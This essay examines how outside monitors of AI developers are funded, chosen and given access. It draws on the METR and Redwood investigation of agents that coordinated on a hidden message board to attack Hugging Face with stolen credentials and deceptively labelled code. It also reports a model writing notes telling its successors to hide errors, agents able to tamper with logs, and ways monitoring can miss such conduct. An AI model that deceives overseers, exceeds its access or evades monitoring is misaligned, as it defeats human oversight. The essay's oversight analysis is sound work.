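Unusually good evidence shows that changing who chooses and pays the monitor can help. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment with 473 of these factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had engineers repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that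 a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the central fund. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than of a model's tendency to deceive. Still, the auditors hired and paid in the usual way often reported readings just under the limit when the true figures were well above it, as one would expect if they were competing for the approval of the plants they inspected.

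AI developers might each pay a levy into a pooled fund, in proportion to their spending on computing. An independent board would use the money to hire evaluators. It would also assign them to developers and decide whether to renew their contracts. The board could give a difficult developer a larger team, and an evaluator that criticised one developer would not lose its income.

The cost would be manageable. Putting three teams at each of five developers would take 90 evaluators. Even at $1 million a year each, they would cost $90 million a year, less than half of what Anthropic alone says it expects to invest annually in connection with Accenture. Setting up a board that the developers don't control would be harder than paying for the evaluators.

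No common fund exists to pay evaluators, but developers could create one without waiting for a government. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in putting more than $10 million into a common fund for safety research. A voluntary fund for evaluators would be vulnerable if a large contributor threatened to leave, so the developers would have to commit their money several years in advance.

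### How the US Justice Department selects a monitor

Prosecutors have more experience of appointing monitors that companies pay for, and they learned early that official appointment can create its own conflicts of interest. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, picked John Ashcroft to monitor Zimmer, a maker of artificial joints. Ashcroft had been Christie's boss as attorney general, and his firm stood to earn between $28 million and $52 million from Zimmer. After an outcry, the Justice Department issued rules for selecting monitors in March 2008.

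The Criminal Division, which handles many of the largest corporate cases, revised its procedure in May 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. Prosecutors decide whether the company needs a monitor at all. They consider how likely the misconduct is to recur, whether a regulator already supervises the company, and how good its own controls are. They also compare the expected benefit with the cost.
2. The company nominates three candidates and names its favourite.
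3. The candidates certify that they have no financial interest in the company and no current or recent relationship with it. The company promises not to hire the monitor for at least three years after the job ends.
4. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one. They can reject the company's favourite or ask for new names.
5. A standing committee, which includes an ethics official, reviews the recommendation. The head of the division and then the office of the deputy attorney general must approve it.
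6. The company signs a contract with the monitor and pays the bills. The monitor is independent of both the company and the government.

The company nominates the monitor, but the department has final approval. The company keeps some influence because it can leave out anyone it fears, but it can't dismiss the monitor for an unwelcome finding.

The 2025 guidance also reduced the cost and scope of monitorships. The department caps monitors' hourly rates and requires them to submit a budget for approval. It wants the monitor's work confined to the misconduct that led to the case, and it expects the monitor, the company and prosecutors to meet at least twice a year. Companies had complained for years, sometimes justifiably, about expensive monitors who kept finding new things to investigate.

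Tight limits on budget and scope would be riskier for AI, because the most important problem may be one nobody anticipated. Under such limits, METR and Redwood Research might have had to stop before they got the missing transcripts from OpenAI. One solution would be to cap the rate of pay but keep a reserve for new leads, and let an official release it without the developer's consent.

Selection by officials also depends on whether the government wants a monitor. In 2024 Boeing agreed to accept one as part of a deal to plead guilty to fraud over the 737 MAX aircraft. A federal judge rejected the deal, partly because it gave the court too little say in choosing the monitor. In 2025 the Justice Department made a new agreement that let Boeing hire a compliance consultant instead.

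AI developers could adopt much of the selection procedure by contract. A developer could nominate three evaluators, and a body it doesn't control could check them for conflicts and choose one. Accenture would struggle to pass the conflict check. The procedure could help even if the developer left its strictest critic off the list. In the example of the four evaluators, a developer might nominate only those with a 60%, 50% and 30% chance of finding the flaw. An outsider who knew the field could pick the one with a 60% chance, which is slightly better than a random draw from all four. But this works only if at least one of the three nominees is good, and there are few good AI evaluators to nominate.

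## Which records the monitor sees

A good evaluator can miss a serious flaw if the developer doesn't share the relevant records. The table compares seven arrangements since July under which outsiders have worked, or will work, inside OpenAI or Anthropic. It leaves out Accenture and SecureBio, whose access at Anthropic is narrower than METR's.

| Engagement | People, time and place | Records opened | Records withheld or left out |
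|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | Three people at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board | The main model, direct access to OpenAI's systems, and events before 26 June or after 13 July |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring system | Two people at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, accompanied and on company devices | Internal code and documentation | Changes to the system after 21 July |
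| METR at Anthropic | Six people from October, with office space and company laptops | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Probably whatever those teams cannot see themselves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people inside the company for four months | Code, selected models and checkpoints, training data, rewards, reasoning, and monitoring records | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods |
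| METR at OpenAI | The first of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Other training runs |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, and safety case documents | How test results affect decisions to release a model |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who will work alongside OpenAI's own | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's internal Slack, which is closed to all four November assessors |

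### Two teams at OpenAI in the summer

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best documented of these engagements, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the three investigators worked and what they found. OpenAI agreed to the terms on 29 July, a day after METR published a list of what such an investigation would need. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

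METR's investigators eventually received most of the relevant transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreement also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

These gaps limited what the investigators could explain. For example, agents on the message board readily took on tasks that other agents assigned to them. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this. If so, the developer helped to cause the problem, but the investigators had no mandate to check.

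OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they kept compromising its systems after 13 July. The investigators could therefore describe one episode in detail but could not say whether it was part of a pattern. METR had argued in its July list that a narrow first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the report came out within seven weeks of the attack. A second, wider investigation should have followed. METR asked in the autumn for access to internal incidents, according to thezvi, but the November agreement covers only one training run.

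The most useful lesson from the investigation is that a monitor's conclusions can depend on who decides which records are relevant. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit, it searched for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. In the fuller data, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. A monitor with only the first set could easily have concluded that nearly all of them did, and would have learned little about the agents that stayed out.

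OpenAI's search shows that the way a developer selects transcripts can give a monitor a distorted picture, even if the transcripts are complete and unedited. OpenAI's staff may not have meant to mislead anyone, since searching for signs of intrusion is a natural way to study one. A monitor should either write the search itself or see exactly how the developer's staff wrote it.

The pilot on OpenAI's monitoring system had started eight days before the terms of the investigation were settled. Soni and Mehraj report for Reuters that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. Both had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them "never left the premises". The researchers found weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their results described an older version by the time they finished.

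The two teams were at OpenAI in the same weeks, but neither seems to have had the job of finding out why the company took so long to recognise its own agents. The pilot team studied the monitoring system, while the investigators studied the agents under terms that excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. A developer can give several teams deep access and still leave an important question that none of them examines.

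Developers have good reasons to insist that monitors use company devices. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company can usually log what people open on its devices, so managers could learn what a monitor is investigating long before it is ready to discuss it. A contract could allow only the developer's security staff to read those logs, and only to investigate a suspected leak.

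### Anthropic's grant to METR

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the October arrangement is meant to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a developer's systems and what the developer understands. Like Apollo, Anthropic wants outsiders to read material it can't publish and report their conclusions.

CNA reported that the six METR staff have internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Defining access this way is more practical than listing the records an evaluator may open, because METR's staff can presumably look into anything unexpected straight away, as the risk team would. At OpenAI in August, the investigators had to request more data and got the fullest set only on their third visit.

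The comparison also limits what METR can see. If Anthropic's risk assessment staff can't see some part of the company's work, METR probably can't either, and that part may be where the risk is. Anthropic could reduce METR's access by accident if it reorganised the risk team and moved some of its systems elsewhere. It would help if METR had a right to request records the team can't see, and if Anthropic had to give a reason for refusing.

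It is too early to know what this access will reveal. METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic came from a separate engagement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work had begun earlier in the year. For the report, METR interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's estimates of their progress. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

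METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. So even if Anthropic shows outsiders everything its insiders can see, everyone may still be unsure. It would be useful for the public to know about that uncertainty, because a company's public statements tend to sound more confident than its researchers are.

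### Whether the November terms keep Altman's promise

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The November terms don't provide that, at least in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

Apollo has the most detailed terms of the four assessors. OpenAI limits its access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. This concession is valuable, but Apollo may find it hard to enforce because it would have to judge OpenAI's reasons for withholding something Apollo has not seen.

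OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may interview, and none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR to "imagine being an 'employee' and only being allowed to talk" to approved coworkers. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety staff OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to drop quietly.

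Apollo Research accepted terms that fall short of its own published standard for outside testing. On 29 September, it wrote that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, it announced a pilot with "scoped rules of access", which it described as a step towards broader rights. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

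OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

There is no settled standard for access, but Altman chose employees as the comparison, and OpenAI knows what its own employees can open. By November there was also a working example, since Anthropic had matched METR's access to that of an existing team a month earlier. In October, as Mother Jones noted, METR wrote that outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI could have started from either Anthropic's arrangement or METR's description and listed its exceptions.

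A fairer defence of OpenAI is that employee-level access would never have meant access to everything. Large companies rarely let all their staff open all their records, and a salesperson at OpenAI presumably can't read the transcripts of a training run. Apollo will see rewards and reasoning from training that many OpenAI employees have probably never seen. The depth of access under the November terms may therefore compare quite well with an ordinary employee's.

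Monitors have a narrower view than employees. An employee can find problems they weren't looking for by overhearing things, reading a discussion in another team's channel, or noticing that a colleague has stopped trusting a test. A monitor restricted to one subject and a list of approved records will mostly miss such problems. Narrow access may be enough to answer Apollo's question about whether training rewarded subversion, but it is a poor way to discover something unexpected, such as hundreds of agents having set up a message board.

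thezvi thinks the access is nothing like that of an employee but is still glad of the agreements, and hopes that OpenAI will use them as a bridge to something better. Nathan Calvin takes a similar view. That is probably the right attitude, provided someone checks whether the bridge gets built.

OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and deeper access to OpenAI's tests. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the monitoring system, but have not settled its scope. If both go ahead and are broader than the first assessments, OpenAI's claim that access will deepen will look sincere. If METR's second assessment ends up narrower than planned, or never starts, Korbak's description will be hard to dispute.

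### The records needed to check one claim

How much a missing record matters depends on what the monitor is assessing. For example, no single record could settle the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is one of the four claims Apollo will assess.

| Record | What it can show | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every place where models run inside the company | Which activity the claim has to cover | Whether some agents worked where nobody was looking |
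| Transcripts with unedited reasoning | What an agent did, and often why | Whether a suspicious action was deliberate |
| Network and file logs that agents cannot alter | Whether the transcripts are accurate | Whether an agent hid or faked some of its actions |
| Alerts, and what staff did about them | Which incidents staff knew of and how they explained them | Whether staff dismissed a real attempt as a bug |
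| The model itself | Whether it repeats the behaviour in similar conditions | Whether an incident was a fluke |
| Training data and rewards | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | Where else the behaviour is likely to appear |
| Staff messages | Odd behaviour that nobody formally reported | Whether employees already doubt the claim |

An incident that OpenAI has disclosed shows how these records are related. UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began writing instructions telling its successors to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. A monitor might find a similar note in a folder that a developer's agents share during ordinary work.

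The note would not prove much by itself, because the agent might have copied the text without any purpose. The agent's reasoning could show whether it wanted later agents to hide something. File logs could show which agents opened the note, and their transcripts could show whether they followed the advice. If the monitor had access to the model, it could give the model the same task with and without the note and compare the results. Training rewards might show that hiding errors had earned higher scores, in which case similar notes would probably exist.

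If the monitor had everything except the reasoning, the developer could say that the note was a clumsy summary of past mistakes, and the monitor would find it hard to show otherwise. If only the file logs were missing, the monitor could still establish that an agent tried to influence its successors, but might not find out how far the advice had spread. If the developer shared only transcripts that its monitoring software had flagged, the monitor might never see the note.

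The case also shows why the wording of the claim matters. Sol wrote its instructions during training, so even alarming instructions would not refute a claim that covers only internal use. A developer and a monitor could also disagree about whether hiding errors from a user counts as subverting the developer. They should settle such questions before anyone reads a transcript, because afterwards each side will know which definition favors it.

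Records can also be incomplete or wrong when they reach the monitor. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct those times with the resources available. The investigators needed the times to work out which agents led and which followed, so they devised a way to estimate them and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

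The investigators also couldn't be certain that the copy of the message board was intact. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted the board and could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw no successful deletion and thought material changes unlikely, but they could not rule them out. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security. A simple measure would be to send a copy of every log, as it is written, to a system that no agent can reach, so that a monitor who arrives weeks later can rely on the copy.

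Apollo's terms cover much of the table above. It can see reasoning, rewards, flagged behaviour and checkpoints, which is more than the investigators had in August. But it can't read staff messages, and it only has access to records for the agreed models and periods. At best, Apollo could say that it found no attempted subversion by those models in those periods. OpenAI's claim has no such limits.

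Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo may not reach a definitive finding, and they will probably be right if the claim holds up. Even perfect access would not change that, because evaluators can refute a claim of this kind but can't prove it. Missing records do much less harm to the search for a counterexample.

### More than anyone can read

The investigators had six days to review the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Most were very long, and many ran to several million tokens (a token averages about three-quarters of an English word). If each were only a million tokens long, one person reading at a normal pace would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 years of full-time work for all of them.

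They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of other agents. METR estimates that the agents used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the agents' speed limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. At that speed, they could in principle have read 1.3 billion tokens in under four minutes.

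The agents weren't very good at this work. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also gave the investigators well over a thousand more pages to read, in analysis that was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

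Some errors were worse than carelessness because they were biased. The AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the change.

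The investigation also had a conflict of interest, because the investigators analysed the attack using Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. METR did not catch Sol lying about its findings, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

Using another developer's model would reduce this conflict, but OpenAI is very unlikely to agree to send its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor's servers. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that problem, although it would probably be less capable of interpreting the transcripts. Perhaps the best compromise is to have the strongest model read everything and a different one recheck a random sample. The monitor could then look closely at the transcripts on which the two models disagree.

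Instead of using AI readers, a monitor can sample the records. How well this works depends on how often the records contain what the monitor is looking for. The investigators sampled messages from the board to check whether their data were complete. They picked 100 at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 messages is enough to estimate a share that large.

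A random sample is unlikely to catch rare behaviour. Suppose a developer's agents produce a million transcripts, of which 100 contain an attempt at subversion. A monitor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 90% chance of finding none of them. An AI that reads all the transcripts, catching 80% of attempts and wrongly flagging 1% of innocent transcripts, would find 80 of the 100 attempts. But it would miss the other 20 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each flagged transcript, a team of six working full-time would need over ten weeks to check them all.

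This supports much of Jacob Krell's criticism of Anthropic's arrangement. He told Global Security Mag that employee-level access means "employee-level volume", and that a small team produces real findings in the areas it reaches but little assurance about the rest. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. More evaluators would help, but even 60 could not read everything. The developer's own staff can't either, which is why they rely on AI to monitor AI. But Anthropic's six evaluators don't have to read more than its risk teams do to understand what those teams understand.

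A monitor with limited time should read the records where an attempt is most likely or would do the most damage. It might read every transcript in which an agent touched the monitoring system or the training code for the next model, plus a small random sample of the rest to check whether it is looking in the right places. The monitor has to choose these priorities itself. METR's November agreement with OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities and choose its searches and experiments, but only within one training run.

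Monitors could test their AI readers the way they test monitoring software, by hiding a few dozen known cases of misbehaviour among real transcripts and counting how many the reader finds and describes correctly. They would then publish the result alongside their conclusions. A finding of no misbehaviour is much stronger evidence from a reader that caught 45 of 50 hidden cases than from one that caught 20. Someone other than the AI reader would have to write realistic test cases, which would take skilled staff away from the assessment. But without the test result, outsiders can't tell whether a clean report reflects well-behaved models or poor reading.

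## Talking to staff and reporting inside the company

A monitor can correctly read all the records it receives but still lack an important one. The developer's staff can help because they know which documents exist, which ones their colleagues trust, and what nobody wrote down.

An episode at OpenAI last spring shows how useful talking to staff could be. According to Not For Private Gain, a team there noticed as early as May that agents in separate sandboxes were leaving one another messages on an improvised board, but did not grasp what this meant. When the agents' activity crashed the service they were using, OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board. A monitor who arrived just after the rebuild would have found no messages, but an engineer who remembered the board could have described it. The monitor might then have asked why supposedly isolated agents could talk to each other, two months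 before they attacked Hugging Face.

Staff can also explain what a record means. If a log marks an alert as resolved, someone may have investigated it for a day or closed it to clear the queue, and the log could look the same either way. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Employees can also be mistaken, protect their own team, or exaggerate to win an internal argument. A monitor should therefore ask several people the same question separately and compare their answers with the records.

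### Who may talk to the monitor

Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. OpenAI decides in advance which employees an assessor may speak to. Apollo Research can suggest names, according to UA.News, and OpenAI says its assessors can ask to meet other employees. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can also speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. OpenAI's summary of METR's access does not mention interviews. This fits Von Arx's impression that only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees.

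A list can direct an assessor to the people who know the subject and spare everyone else interruptions. But it also means that the assessor needs permission to ask a question. At Anthropic, by contrast, employees presumably have to answer an assessor's questions unless they have a reason not to.

Suppose 200 people work on a model and five of them know about a serious problem. If the developer approved 20 of the 200 at random to talk to an assessor, there would be about a 41% chance that the list included at least one of the five. That chance would be higher if the developer chose the best-informed people, and could be much lower if it chose the most loyal. An assessor who sees only the list can't easily tell how the developer chose it.

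The rule for unlisted employees who approach Apollo themselves is more worrying, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This causes only a short delay for an engineer who wants to mention a useful data set, but an engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a failure could not explain the problem to Apollo until OpenAI was involved. Many people in that position would say nothing, though they are the ones an outside assessor most needs to hear from.

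OpenAI could protect its secrets without this rule. Apollo's team will already read training data and the reasoning of unreleased models, so the company must trust them with sensitive material anyway. It could let the team listen to any employee who comes forward and require the team to keep technical details confidential. If OpenAI wanted a representative to know about these conversations, it could choose someone outside the employee's chain of command.

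The list is more restrictive because Apollo has no access to Slack. An assessor who could read staff messages would see who doubted a safeguard and could ask to meet them. Without the messages, Apollo has to guess which names to suggest.

### What Apollo can publish from a conversation

Apollo's contract also restricts how it can use what employees say. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo may not publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

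Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off part of the monitoring software for two weeks because it was slowing a training run. Apollo would first look for the change in the software's configuration records. If it found the change, it could report the gap without an attestation, although OpenAI could still ask Apollo to redact confidential details. If the records were missing or outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain that it was less sure the software would have caught an attempt at subversion.

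The rule prevents an assessor from publishing one employee's mistake as a fact about the company. It also encourages the assessor to treat interviews as leads and then look for better evidence. An attestation from OpenAI is more useful than an anonymous remark because the company is responsible for it. California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a false attestation on that subject could get OpenAI into legal trouble.

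The rule works much better for facts about systems than for facts about people. A change to monitoring software usually leaves traces in code or logs. But a manager who presses a team to drop a test may do it in a meeting or on Slack, and a team that privately believes a safeguard doesn't work may never write that down. Apollo would then have no independent way to confirm what it had heard, and OpenAI would have little reason to attest to it.

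Readers can learn less from OpenAI's refusal to attest to a statement if it often refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose that one in five of the statements Apollo submits is seriously damaging, and that OpenAI would refuse to attest to 60% of those. If it refused only 10% of the harmless ones, a refusal would raise the chance that a statement was damaging from 20% to 60%. If it refused 40% of the harmless ones, perhaps because its lawyers are reluctant to sign statements, the chance would rise only to about 27%. A cautious legal department could therefore make refusals nearly meaningless even if nobody meant to hide anything. Apollo should publish how many attestations it requested and received, and the subject of each refusal where it can.

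A request can also expose the employee behind it. OpenAI knows whom Apollo has interviewed, so if Apollo talks to three people about monitoring and then asks about a two-week gap in it, the company can make a good guess at who mentioned it. Apollo could reduce this risk by sending its requests in batches and mixing in questions that came from documents. OpenAI could help by promising not to try to identify sources, though employees would have to believe the promise.

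### The three dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October, six weeks before it announced these rules. All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The table gives the researchers' own accounts, as reported by The Indian Express (2026), Associated Press (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

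| Researcher | Work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Commitments across companies to keep AI agents' reasoning open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
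| Wang | Safety work, and advocacy for slowing down AI development | She accessed an executive's email | She had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

The researchers think these reasons were pretexts. Korbak had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes this is why it fired him. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. A letter they published on 8 October says he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

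OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. The company told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

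Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three and that it cited their handling of information. The complaint apparently included contact with outside evaluators, since OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond such contact. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, whether anyone was harmed, or what the further breach was. METR, which might know what Korbak and Balesni told it, declined to comment. Nobody has published the findings of the internal investigation, and the descriptions of what OpenAI told each researcher come from the researchers.

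OpenAI's history gives some support to the researchers. thezvi cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after an outcry.

There is also evidence on the other side. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for a slower pace, so support for slowing down can hardly explain the firings by itself. Korbak had also posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. If OpenAI fired people for any criticism, it would probably have objected to the post sooner.

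Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked if less troublesome employees had broken it. To test this, someone would need to know how the company had treated similar breaches before, which outsiders can't find out.

OpenAI holds the records, so it could do a lot to settle the dispute. It could give each researcher a written explanation, as Balesni has invited it to. It could also let someone independent read the investigation file and say whether the evidence supports the dismissals. Some disputed facts should be easy to check. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access to the mailbox, there is probably a record of the request.

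The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. This hasn't happened. The company signed an agreement with METR in November, though a narrower one than METR had proposed. The researchers also feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is harder to assess because frightened employees tend not to say so in public. But that fear is reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Its staff know that the company fired the main contact for an outside investigation, and that he says he was fired for how he communicated with the investigators. If OpenAI does not explain what he did wrong, careful employees will avoid even communication with investigators that the company might allow.

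The most practical request in the researchers' letter was that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. thezvi thinks a key early test will be whether the rules are clear and good. By that test, the November terms are better for the people on Apollo's list, who can talk with more confidence than Korbak could in the summer. They help unlisted employees much less, because those employees know that Apollo will have to involve the company.

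### The committee above the managers

A monitor needs someone above the company's managers to tell if they ignore a finding. At OpenAI this would naturally be the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety practices. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Sam Altman sat on it until 2024.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money more easily. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reached a parallel agreement. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that, under the main terms, decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that formally controls the business, but not on the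 business's own board. He has "full observation rights" at the business board's meetings and access to the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a system it considers unsafe. Kolter described the power more mildly, saying that members can "request delays" until the company has put certain safeguards in place. But Jennings announced that the committee could require safeguards, or even halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever used this power, because its proceedings are confidential.

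These formal powers are substantial, but they would have been of limited use last summer, when the danger came from OpenAI's internal tests. A committee that mainly reviews releases may not look at a model until the company has been using it internally for months. What Kolter learns also depends on what managers tell the business board. The team that noticed the message board in May didn't understand its significance, so it had little reason to warn the directors.

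An outside monitor could correct some of this by telling the committee about problems that staff have missed or played down. The White House Accord already expects outside assessors to report to a committee of the board. For this to work at OpenAI, assessors need the right to write to the committee without showing managers first. The committee also needs people who can understand what it receives, because four part-time members could not evaluate a dispute over training rewards by themselves. When the memorandum was new, Nathan Calvin was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's group, particularly if it could hire staff.

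The committee is only partly independent. Its other three members also sat on OpenAI's board when the memorandum was signed, so they were responsible for the company's success as well as its safety. Still, OpenAI made its promises about the committee to two attorneys general, so those promises are harder to drop than an ordinary corporate policy.

The dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the board's safety committee, but the public replies came from OpenAI's research leaders and a spokesperson. The committee may have looked into the matter privately, but employees would have seen management answer a complaint about management. If the committee wants staff and monitors to bring it problems, it should reply to them itself, even if it can only confirm that it is investigating.

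Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its safety policy. The 2024 version of that policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the officer, and a way to take complaints about the officer to the board.

The trust is more independent of the company's profits than OpenAI's committee, but it is further from daily decisions. It can replace directors who ignore a danger, which could take months, while OpenAI's committee can delay a particular model. METR would probably want to reach both the board and the trust, because the board can act on a finding quickly and the trust can act if the board does not.

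### What the law protects

Internal reporting channels are of little use if employees expect to be fired for using them. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects only some employees. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers, or use a contract to prevent the report. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

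The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the rules SB 53 imposes on it. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

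The second ground is broad because the statute requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. OpenAI's framework for this purpose is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out the company's technical and organisational procedures for managing catastrophic risks. An employee who reports that OpenAI skipped one of those procedures may therefore be protected even if nobody was in immediate danger.

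SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove than in many lawsuits. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. If Korbak could show that his warnings to managers met the statute's conditions and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence of the breach of trust that it has so far declined to describe.

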